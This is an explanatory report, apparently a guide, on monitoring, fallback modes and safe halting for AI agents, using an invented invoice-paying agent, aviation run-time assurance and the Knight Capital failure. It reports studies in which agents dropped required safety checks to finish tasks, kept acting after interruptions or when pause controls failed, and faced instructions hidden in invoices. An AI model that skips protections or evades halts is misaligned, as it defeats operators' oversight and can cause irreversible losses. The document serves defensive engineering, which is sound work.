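| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

The 38.7-second warning is of little use because, at that threshold, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the only threshold without false alarms, the warning was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios.

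Unlike the driving software, the household robot in a second test ran on a language model, GPT-4o mini. Halting the robot at θ = 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes from 41% to 3%, but it also cut completed tasks from 59% to 10%. When the monitor sent the model a warning instead, 14% of outcomes were unsafe and 48% of tasks were completed.

Thirty runs per scenario is also too few for the method's formal guarantee, which the researchers calculate requires at least 185. The chain contains only the facts that someone chose to include, so if none of them concerns the supplier file, P_safe stays at 95% even while the agent pays the wrong companies.

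### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them fall outside its validated assumptions. A monitor detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It produces 9.5 real alarms a day and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9 alarms in 100 are real. In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and a share r of actions outside the assumptions,

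share of alarms that are real = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Because assumptions fail so rarely, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

Detectors that have been measured do worse than this hypothetical one. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if their detector were set to flag 10% of good runs, 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. They conclude that it should rank runs for human review, not replace that review.

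A detector can score well on a balanced test set and still raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced test sets for a small model trained to spot faulty plans. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of faults detected. If half the plans in a test are faulty, a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall flags 10% of the good plans. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, but only one faulty plan in 1,000, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

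Checking flagged actions a second time can remove most of the false alarms. If a different monitor with the same error rates re-examines the 109 daily alarms, about 9 real ones and 1 false one remain, so about 90% are real. This works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which they won't if both read the same outdated supplier file.

### Where to set the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers the alarm. A stricter threshold makes alarms more trustworthy but misses more cases, as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found across several detectors of unfamiliar prompts. The right threshold depends on how bad a needless fallback is compared with a miss.

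In the invented example below, each missed failure costs 500 euros. The columns show the combined daily cost of misses and needless fallbacks at three prices per needless fallback. A 10-cent fallback might be an automatic second look-up, and a 20-euro one might be half an hour of the clerk's time.

| Setting | Detected | False alarms | At €0.10 | At €1 | At €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | **€100** | €550 | €10,040 |
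| Medium | 95% | 1% | €260 | **€350** | €2,248 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | €1,501 | €1,510 | **€1,700** |

As the fallback gets more expensive, the best threshold moves from sensitive to strict. The general rule is to act on an alarm when

p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_miss)

where p is the probability that this alarm is real. At 20 euros against 500, that is 3.8%. The average alarm at the medium setting clears this easily, at 9%, yet the strict setting is cheaper. The reason is that only 2.7% of the extra alarms gained by moving from strict to medium are real, and those extra alarms decide whether the move pays.

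One monitor can have several thresholds. The invoice agent's software could look up the account number again at a low score and call the clerk only at a high one. People stop reading alarms that are nearly always false, and the formula doesn't account for this. That is a reason to set a somewhat higher threshold than it suggests when the alarm goes to a person.

### The alarm has to come before the payment

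An alarm prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to respond before an irreversible step. Suppose the invoice agent sends an order every 30 seconds, and a separate program compares the bank statement with the ledger every hour. The batch of forty takes 20 minutes, so the agent may send every order before the program finds the first double payment. Running the same comparison for each invoice just before its order goes out prevents the loss.

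For office work, the speed of a check usually matters less than where it happens, because an action such as a bank transfer can wait a second. ProbGuard needed less than 50 milliseconds per decision for the household robot once it had stored the probabilities. Advani's detector takes 32 milliseconds and is 17 to 27 times faster than a reviewing model, which implies that the reviewing model takes between half a second and a second.

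Some assumptions fail only after the irreversible step, as with "pending", and the monitor can then protect only the orders that follow. If the agent waits for each reply before sending the next order, the monitor can stop it after one uncertain payment, but sending all forty orders at once could leave forty uncertain payments.

### When the monitor falls silent

No alarm may mean that all is well, or that the monitor has crashed. The software therefore needs a default for when the monitor returns no result. If a check fails with an error, Reddy and colleagues' software records the error and carries out the call anyway, so that bugs in the checks don't block good calls.

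Letting an action proceed when its check crashes is reasonable in an experiment but risky for payments, because untested inputs are the most likely to crash a check. If a bad import puts company names in the account-number column, a check that expects digits may crash on every row, and every payment then goes through unchecked.

The alternative is to require a new approval from the monitor before each payment and to treat a missing response as an alarm. Similarly, under UN Regulation 157, a driver who has shown no recent sign of being available counts as unavailable. If the monitor is down 0.1% of the time, this default holds back about 10 of 10,000 actions a day, far fewer than the 100 false alarms in the earlier example. But the outages may come all at once, and two hours without a monitor on the day invoices are due could be expensive. A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep reading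 invoices while the monitor is down but not send money.

A monitor can also keep running after it stops receiving data. If the bank's statement feed stops at noon, the hourly comparison will report no double payments that afternoon because it has no new entries to compare. The software can catch this by also checking how old the data is. The company can also submit a deliberately wrong order to a test account every morning and start the batch only if the alarm goes off.

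## How can an agent keep working with reduced powers?

After an alarm, an agent can often keep doing part of its job if ordinary software removes the permissions that the failed assumption has made unsafe. The idea comes from aircraft and industrial control, where engineers can sometimes prove that the reduced mode is safe. Nobody can prove this for most agent tasks. In tests from November 2026, agents that worked around a failed tool often dropped a safety check while doing so.

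### A capable controller, a simple one and a switch

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (914 metres) above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a design called the Simplex architecture. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system normally, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. A switch gives control to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. In the F-16, the pilot was the capable controller, and the automatic system, which could perform only one manoeuvre, was the backup.

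The hard part is defining "can still recover". Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set C_A, which contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule, from the smaller safe set C_S. A state is in C_S if the trusted controller can keep the system within the rules indefinitely from there. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away is in C_A because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside C_S because it can't stop in time.

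The switch looks one step ahead. If x is the current state, u_des the action that the capable controller wants, u_b the trusted controller's action and F(x, u) the state that follows, the switch carries out

u_des if F(x, u_des) is in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

A system that starts in C_S stays there, because the switch accepts an action only if the next state is in C_S. Otherwise the trusted controller acts, which by definition keeps the system in C_S. This holds whatever the capable controller does, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. That would suit agents, whose language models change often.

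For a car that can brake at 4 m/s², C_S contains the combinations of speed v and distance d from a wall for which v² ≤ 2 × 4 × d. At 50 metres, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h). Suppose the car is travelling at 19 m/s at that distance, the capable controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the switch checks every tenth of a second. One step later the car would be 48.1 metres away at 19.2 m/s, below the limit of 19.6 m/s, so the switch allows the acceleration. After another step of acceleration, the car would be 46.2 metres away at 19.4 m/s, above the limit of 19.2 m/s, so the switch applies the brakes instead. The car stops two metres short of the wall.

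The same rule can work for payments if the bank allows cancellation. Suppose customers can cancel an order within ten minutes, and the invoice agent's fallback routine needs one minute to check and cancel each order. If the agent sends an order every 30 seconds and no confirmations arrive, the routine can still cancel ten outstanding orders in time, but not eleven, so the switch has to hold back the eleventh. If the bank executes orders immediately, no wrong payment is recoverable in this sense.

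The proof covers only mistakes by the capable controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system is safe only if the trusted controller and the switch run correctly.

### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call the broader approach run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to work on Simplex by Seto and others in 1998 and by Sha in 2001, who wrote of "using simplicity to control complexity". In 2017 the standards body ASTM published the first version of its standard for the approach, which covered unmanned aircraft. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the unproven part the complex function and the trusted part the recovery function. A person may serve as either one. A safety monitor switches between them at a threshold that designers derive from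 the limits the aircraft must never break.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, describe a test of coverage. Wherever the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers have to build it or forbid operation there. By the same test, a company that can neither detect a wrong refund nor reverse one shouldn't let its agent make refunds.

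The trusted parts must also meet the standard of evidence that the task demands, which is difficult. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the decision to switch may involve so much uncertainty that it needs machine learning. In that case, the switch is at least as hard to assure as the function it guards. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that safe switching depends on how well engineers know the states from which the trusted controller can recover. If they underestimate this region, the switch acts needlessly, and if they overestimate it, the switch acts too late.

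Needless switching matters because people turn off systems that annoy them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots disable the F-16 system. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit, and did not count a rescue as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

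### Driving on more slowly

Basic Simplex has two modes, but nuclear power stations usually have three layers of control. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a normal control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that can keep it within a safe range while it keeps producing power, and a shutdown system that stops it. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) makes a similar case for driverless cars, where a car that must finish its trip after a fault needs more working equipment than one that only has to stop.

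Driving researchers have two ways to define what a degraded vehicle may still do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes one of them, the restricted operational domain proposed by Colwell and colleagues. This is the part of the normal domain in which a vehicle with a degraded subsystem can still drive. For example, a car that has lost its long-range sensor might continue at 40 km/h and perhaps complete its trip.

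*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) divides the domain by conditions instead, into "micro-ODDs", each with its own safety limits. For two cars at 90 km/h, it calculates a safe following distance of 727 metres if the car behind is on ice and the one in front can brake at full force, and about 40 metres if both have good grip. A car with a single rule for its whole domain would have to leave 727 metres even on a dry summer day. With micro-ODDs, it can keep the shorter gap until it detects or expects ice, such as on a bridge in near-freezing weather.

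Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs still leaves uncertainty about whether the car has chosen the right one, so it helps only if the car can tell the conditions apart. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a separate trusted backup for each micro-ODD, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and cameras with speed control on a highway.

Micro-ODDs also let a manufacturer start small. Its first vehicle could stay below 20 km/h in most conditions, and the manufacturer could permit higher speeds in particular conditions after testing them. A company could introduce an invoice agent the same way, letting it only write drafts at first and then make payments to one group of suppliers at a time. If something went wrong, the company could return the agent to a mode it had already tested.

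### A ladder for the invoice agent

The ladder below has invented limits. Each mode allows less than the one above it.

| Mode | Trigger | What the agent may still do | Condition for moving back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | The clerk finds that the agent misread an amount | Pay up to 500 euros per invoice and 5,000 per day | The clerk has checked the next 60 payments and found no error |
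| Approval for each payment | A monitor suspects that some invoices contain instructions aimed at the agent | Prepare orders, which the software sends once the clerk approves them | The clerk has removed the suspect invoices and found out where they came from |
| Drafts only | The bank gives an untested reply | Read records and write draft orders, with no access to payments or the ledger | Every uncertain order is settled, and the agent has passed tests with the new reply |
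| Read-only | The supplier file or the ledger may be wrong | Look up records and payment statuses, and report discrepancies to the clerk | A person has corrected the records and compared them with an independent copy |
| Halt | The agent tries to get around a restriction, or the software can't enforce one | Nothing | A person has found the cause and restarts the agent |

The triggers differ because each mode protects against different mistakes. Lower limits reduce the agent's maximum daily loss from 60,000 euros to 5,000, which helps if it occasionally misreads an amount, but much less if every payment goes to the wrong company. Drafts work well in the "pending" case, since the invoices are fine and only the bank's behaviour is in doubt. After a faulty re-import of the supplier file, however, the agent should only read, because every draft would contain a wrong account number and somebody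 might send the whole batch on Monday.

For the same reason, the software should go straight to the mode that fits the failure, without trying each less restrictive mode first. If two triggers occur together, the stricter mode applies, as in the autonomy envelope of Bensalem and colleagues.

Conventional software has to enforce the mode, as with the payment limits. Removing the payment tool is enough if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. If the agent also has a command line and can read the bank password, the company has to withdraw the password too.

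### Why returning takes more evidence than leaving

Suppose the bank answers "pending" to a quarter of all orders. After each "pending", the software switches the agent to drafting payments instead of sending them, and switches it back as soon as a small test order is accepted. Over a batch of forty invoices, the agent will send about ten payments of uncertain status, the same number as with no fallback. If the software keeps the agent on drafts after the first "pending", the agent will send only one.

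Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns to normal as soon as the warning clears, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state of the system or a person's decision. The F-16 system is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Engineers often set a minimum waiting time before the trusted controller hands back control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each of its two controllers is stable alone. The trusted controller therefore keeps control long enough for the vehicle to settle. A minimum wait is less useful for the invoice agent, because waiting doesn't repair a supplier file.

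Another common safeguard, known as hysteresis, is to set a lower threshold for lifting a restriction than for imposing it. For example, the software might restrict the agent when the estimated chance of a fault exceeds 10%, and lift the restriction only when it falls below 2%. An estimate that fluctuates around 10% then causes one change of mode instead of dozens.

Returning to payments too early is also worse than switching to drafts needlessly, because it can send money to the wrong company, while a needless switch only takes up some of the clerk's afternoon. One misread amount proves that the agent can misread amounts, but a run of correct payments is weak evidence that the problem has gone. If the agent misreads one invoice in twenty, it still has a 36% chance of getting the next twenty right (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 correct invoices to bring that chance below 5%, so the ladder requires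 60.

A restricted agent may also stop producing evidence of whether the fault is still there. In drafts mode it sends no orders, so the bank never returns "pending" and the monitor raises no alert. Somebody has to test the connection deliberately, for instance with a small payment to the company's own account. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* suggests a similar test for cars, which could brake occasionally to check that the brakes still work as expected.

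### Agents that drop a safety check to finish the job

An agent may treat a missing tool as an obstacle to work around. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a protective tool fails. Their tasks required a backup before editing a file, a scan before uploading one, or an access check before querying a database. In some runs the researchers made that step fail temporarily, but they never told the agents to skip it.

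In the first experiment, with seven models and 756 runs, agents went ahead without the protection after a targeted failure in 41 of 249 runs, about one in six. Random failures led to nine more cases. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed its task, so a company that checked only the results would have counted them as successes. Even when nothing failed, agents lacked a required protection in a third of runs.

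Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped protections about equally often whether the tool reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown status. In 68 runs, an agent planned to continue even after a tool had verified signed evidence that the protection was missing.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, ties each requirement to the effect of an action, so the requirement applies whichever route the agent takes. Before any upload, ARGUS requires evidence that this version of the file has passed a scan and that the agent may send it to this destination. If the agent proposes a different route, ARGUS can first test it in an isolated copy of the system. A plan that edits a file before backing it up fails this test because the original is already gone. ARGUS checks the conditions again just before the real action.

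A third of a further 864 runs lacked ARGUS's checks, and all 97 losses of protection occurred in those runs. A correctly built gate should achieve this, but only for the tools that pass through it. The effect on useful work is more informative. After failures, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of its tasks safely when the software only refused unsafe actions, and 64% when it also gave guidance on permitted alternatives. DeepSeek Flash's share rose from 78% to 100%. Two other models gained little, one of them because it already completed nearly everything.

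If the service that checks account numbers goes down, the invoice agent might use the number printed on the invoice instead. This is dangerous because a fraudster would put a false number there. An ARGUS-style gate would block the payment and could direct the agent to last month's bank statement.

ARGUS is also relevant to how an agent returns to normal. In scripted tests that included payments, 112 operations relied on permission that had been withdrawn, had expired or was otherwise no longer valid. The original design allowed all 112, and a version that rechecked permission at the moment of action blocked them all. When the invoice agent regains its powers, the software should recheck any approval the clerk gave before the fault.

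### A power-grid agent with a simple substitute

Some tasks have a simple substitute for the language model. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a simulated system that restores electricity after an outage. Five agents running on GPT-5.4 share the planning, memory and explanation. They may choose only from a list of possible actions, such as repairing a line or starting a generator. Conventional software simulates each plan and rejects any step that would overload a line or push the voltage out of range.

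If the deciding agent returns nothing, or returns something the software can't read or match to a plan, a fixed formula chooses the plan with the highest score:

S = λ₁ L + λ₂ N − λ₃ V − λ₄ I

L is the restored load weighted by priority, N the number of critical sites restored, V the voltage violations and I the line overloads. The operator sets the weights λ. The formula needs no language model and always gives the same answer for the same plans.

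In the reliability test on the largest network, every output was valid, so the fallback formula was never used and the results don't show how well it works. The fallback also runs only when output is missing or invalid, so a well-formed but poor choice is accepted if it passes the physical checks.

A separate comparison by Chowdhury and Li gives some idea of how well a simple substitute could perform. They also ran a conventional search program that tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, and a version with one language-model agent instead of five. The figures are the weighted load restored on the largest network, averaged over the same 25 test outages.

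| Method | After 10 actions | After 15 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Five language-model agents | 3.23 | 4.63 |
| Conventional search | 2.47 | 4.47 |
| One language-model agent | 2.26 | 3.32 |

On all three networks, the search program restored 76% to 97% as much as the five agents did, and more than the single agent did. For this task, reverting to conventional software would probably reduce performance less than reverting to a simpler arrangement of language models.

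### Most tasks have no such substitute

The search program works because a simulator can predict what each action will do. No comparable program can finish a half-written legal brief or repair unfamiliar code, and nobody can compute the next state after an agent e-mails a supplier. For such tasks, the switching rule lacks both the backup program u_b and the next-state function F. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* says that how to adapt Simplex to language-model agents is an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI advice in industry, borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted model and an independent check, but says it does not offer the formal guarantees.

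In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that a system can be safe with a backup controller that hasn't been proven safe, if software checks the backup's plans as it runs. If the backup finds no new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. They used neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the software still has to predict what a plan will lead to, so the method is far more useful for flying aircraft than for handling e-mail.

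In practice, the trusted controller doesn't have to finish the task. The F-16 system can't fly the mission and only keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground. For the invoice agent, a few lines of code that stop sending orders and save the status of the outstanding ones may be enough, because most invoices can wait. The agent can continue harmless work in the meantime. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that the most credible systems in power, robotics, communications and supercomputing all limit what the agent may do alone, and that many can also undo its actions or revert to something simpler. Tasks in which waiting causes harm are still hard to handle this way.

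A smaller language model can attempt the whole task, but switching to it may add errors when the work is already unusual. Suppose the normal model misreads 4% of odd-looking invoices and the backup misreads 12%. If the software switches models because a batch of forty invoices looks odd, the expected number of misread invoices rises from 1.6 to 4.8. The backup may also fail on the same inputs as the first model, and it has to continue a half-finished task from the record.

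A model's size doesn't reliably predict how safely it behaves when a tool fails. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini skipped the required protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs with a targeted failure. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36, while such failures made the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro lose protections more often. Switching models also takes the invoice agent outside its validated conditions. A backup model makes most sense when the usual one is unavailable, and only if the company has tested it on the same work and limits it to drafts.

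## When should an agent halt, and what is a safe state to halt in?

An agent should halt when no reduced mode protects against the suspected fault, and when the harm it might do by continuing outweighs the harm of waiting for a person. The halt is safe only if the work the agent leaves behind does no further damage in the meantime. That depends mostly on what developers prepare before the agent starts.

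### The software equivalent of the hard shoulder

An agent is in a state comparable to a car stopped on the hard shoulder if it meets five checkable conditions.

| Condition | How to check it | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| No new outside effects | The logs of outside systems show no action after the halt | The bank receives no further orders |
| No harmful half-finished change | Each step is complete, reversed or marked as uncertain | The ledger shows every order sent as paid, rejected or uncertain |
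| Access released | An attempt to use the agent's login fails | The payment login no longer works, and colleagues can edit the supplier file again |
| Progress recorded | Someone who wasn't there can continue from the record | A list of paid, unpaid and uncertain invoices, with the reason for the halt |
| A person told | A named person has confirmed the message | The clerk has replied |

Existing tests cover parts of this list. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, counts a pause as safe if the agent stops changing things, holds or cancels queued work, saves its progress, reports its status and waits for explicit confirmation before resuming. An agent fails if it acknowledges the interruption but carries on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands. This simpler measure is easy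 to score, but it would fail an invoice agent that made one last query to find out whether a payment had gone through. Counting only commands that change something would be better for such agents.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a "safe-halt path" for an agent that diagnoses battery faults in a fleet of vehicles. If data are missing, evidence conflicts or any other check fails, a supervising component ensures that the agent takes no action on the vehicle, gives a short explanation and immediately passes the case to a person. This works well when the check fails before the agent acts, but an agent that is halfway through a payment also has to settle that payment.

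It also matters where someone stops the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places to do so and notes that none of them undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that a person would need afterwards. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that the pause, cancel and timeout controls in several agent frameworks, the software kits on which developers build agents, don't reliably block outside effects. One part of a run may send something while another part waits for approval. The remedy is a gate outside the framework that every outside action has to pass. The invoice agent's software should therefore withdraw the agent's permission to pay at that gate, which blocks payments even if the program keeps running.

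### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a halt

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because its trading software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes. The software used no language model, but a failure to halt an agent would look much the same. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

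Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. All eight still contained an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. When orders with that setting arrived, the eighth server ran the old function. Knight had moved the function's counter in 2005 without retesting, so the function no longer counted the shares it had traded and never stopped. Knight's system made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

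Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others short. At the average pace, the total would have passed $2 million in about a second, so only an automatic halt could have enforced the limit.

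The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because customers' orders were still arriving with the reused setting, which made those servers run the old function too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle current conditions.

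Knight should have disconnected the system before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting this software when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect it. A halt would have left Knight with the shares it already held, whose value could still change. But the loss averaged about 10 million dollars per minute of trading, far more than a few minutes' needless interruption would probably have cost. Knight also agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

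The invoice agent's developers could make a similar mistake by reinstalling last month's version when "pending" appears, since that version may not handle the new reply any better.

### Tools for leaving work in order

Databases prevent half-finished changes by using transactions, which are groups of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the invoice agent marks an invoice as paid and updates the supplier's balance in one transaction, a crash can't leave only one of those changes in place. The transaction can't include the payment itself, though, because the bank keeps its own records. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that offer guarantees about outside effects and concludes that a local transaction or log is not enough, because the guarantees also depend on mechanisms such as reversal or the detection of duplicate requests.

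The software can at least record what it is about to do, as Nowaczyk recommends. It writes "sending order 60" before it contacts the bank and "confirmed" once the bank has replied. Anyone who later finds the first entry without the second knows that order 60 may already have been paid and shouldn't be paid again without checking.

A repeated order does no harm if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. To achieve this, the software attaches a reference to each order, and the bank ignores a second order with the same reference. Conventional code should create the reference, for example from the invoice number, because a language model may write a different one the second time.

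This matters most when an agent restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents repeated an outside action in ten of ten runs when restored from a checkpoint, and in none of ten runs without a restore. None of the 12 agent frameworks it surveyed guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

Access that expires helps when an agent stops without warning. Suppose the agent has to renew its payment login every five minutes. If it freezes, the login lapses even if nobody notices. Its permission to look up orders whose status is uncertain should last longer.

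Some work involves several systems or takes too long for a single transaction. For such cases, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga divides the work into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which is a small transaction with its own compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. If all the compensating actions work, the saga ends in one of two ways:

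T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ  or  T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Cancelling in reverse order protects steps that depend on earlier ones.

A saga gives weaker protection than a transaction because other people can see and act on each step as soon as it is complete. If the invoice agent pays for goods by mistake and recovers the money an hour later, the supplier may already have shipped them. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses to cancel. The software must then retry or pass the problem to a person.

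### What can't be undone

Some actions have no adequate compensation. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Class | What it takes to undo the action | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looks up a payment |
| R1, restorable | Put back a saved copy | Edits a draft order that nobody else has seen |
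| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Sends an order that the bank will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Pays the wrong company, which has to agree to a refund |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | E-mails suppliers' bank details to an outsider |

An agent can undo a change exactly only if someone saved the complete earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outside party has seen the change or acted on it. A sent message fails the last requirement because deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget it. For the same reason, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure of data.

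Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, most of which only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, also with AI help, the ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were stricter in 67, so the true share of irreversible tools may be higher.

Even an undo that works as intended can do damage. In each of eight tests, someone else edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, a command to undo the latest change removed a colleague's newer work from the history and left the agent's change in place. If the company restored Friday's copy of the ledger on Monday afternoon, it would lose every payment the clerk had entered by hand that morning. The software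 should reverse only the agent's own entries and ask a person about any that someone has changed since.

### Sixty payments out of a hundred

Suppose the company has raised the invoice agent's limit to 100 invoices per run, and today's batch contains 100 invoices of 500 euros each. The agent has just sent the 60th payment order but hasn't yet recorded it in the ledger. A monitor then warns that the account numbers in the supplier file may be matched to the wrong suppliers. If they are, all 60 payments went to the wrong companies, and the remaining 40 would too.

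The agent can stop at once, or it can first ask the bank about the 60th order and record the answer. It can also finish the batch, or recall all 60 payments and then halt. One way to compare these choices is

expected cost = expected harm + cost per hour of the halted state × hours until someone resolves it

The comparison below uses these invented figures:

- A payment to the wrong company costs 250 euros on average, or 100 euros if the agent recalls it immediately.
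- Each recall costs 15 euros in fees and staff time.
- Leaving 40 invoices unpaid costs 10 euros an hour, and leaving all 100 unpaid costs 25 euros an hour.
- If the agent stops at once, there is a one in ten chance that a later run pays the 60th invoice again and loses 500 euros.

In the table, p is the probability that the file has slipped and T is the hours until the clerk deals with the problem. Sixty-four hours is the time from 5 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday.

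| Choice | Expected cost in euros | p = 2%, T = 2 | p = 2%, T = 64 | p = 50%, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 15,000p + 50 + 10T | 370 | 990 | 7,570 |
| Finish the current payment | 15,000p + 10T | **320** | 940 | 7,520 |
| Finish the batch | 25,000p | 500 | **500** | 12,500 |
| Reverse | 6,000p + 900 + 25T | 1,070 | 2,620 | **3,950** |

Finishing the current payment and then halting is cheaper than finishing the batch when p is greater than T/1,000. Reversing the payments is cheaper than either when p is greater than 0.1 + T/600. If the clerk comes within two hours, the agent should finish the batch if the probability of a fault is below 0.2%, halt and reverse the payments if it is above about 10%, and finish the current payment and then halt if it is in between. Over a weekend, the two thresholds rise to 6.4% and about 21%.

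When a weak alarm comes on a Friday evening, the cheapest choice is to keep paying invoices, because the wait for a person is so long. The company can change this by having someone on call. At p = 2%, reducing the wait from 64 hours to two lowers the cost of the best choice from 500 euros to 320, so it's worth paying up to 180 euros per alarm for someone to come. This assumes that every hour of waiting costs the same. If no invoices are due before Wednesday, waiting over the weekend costs almost nothing, and halting is better even when the alarm is weak.

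Stopping at once is never the best option in this example, because the figures assume that recording the 60th payment is harmless. That assumption may be false if the alarm suggests that an attacker controls the agent. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros while the agent finishes its work adds 100 euros to the expected cost, twice as much as the risk of a double payment adds. The company can avoid choosing between these risks by having separate code, which doesn't use the language model, withdraw the agent's access and then settle the 60th order.

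Reversal is riskier than it appears in the table. A system that may be faulty would have to take 60 new outside actions, and if the alarm is false, those actions would take money from 60 suppliers who were owed it. A person should normally approve a reversal first, even though each hour of waiting may make the money harder to recover. The recalls should use the bank's order numbers, because the supplier file is in doubt.

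### Agents that undo their own mistakes

Experiments so far give little reason to leave reversal to the language model. Perera and colleagues asked agents to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Each set-up had three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with written instructions on how to recover. *SagaLLM* (2025), a system that plans compensating actions in advance, succeeded once, and the researchers' own system, RAC, succeeded twice. With the stronger GPT-5.4, none succeeded. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but the results show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

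RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries the call, then looks for another tool that could do the same job, and finally works backwards through the log, compensating for each completed call. Conventional code controls this sequence, but in the booking test a language model chose the compensating action for each tool. Developers can specify the compensating actions themselves, which is a sensible precaution for payments. If RAC finds no compensating action, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. For an agent that pays invoices, it would be safer to assume that the tool did have side effects.

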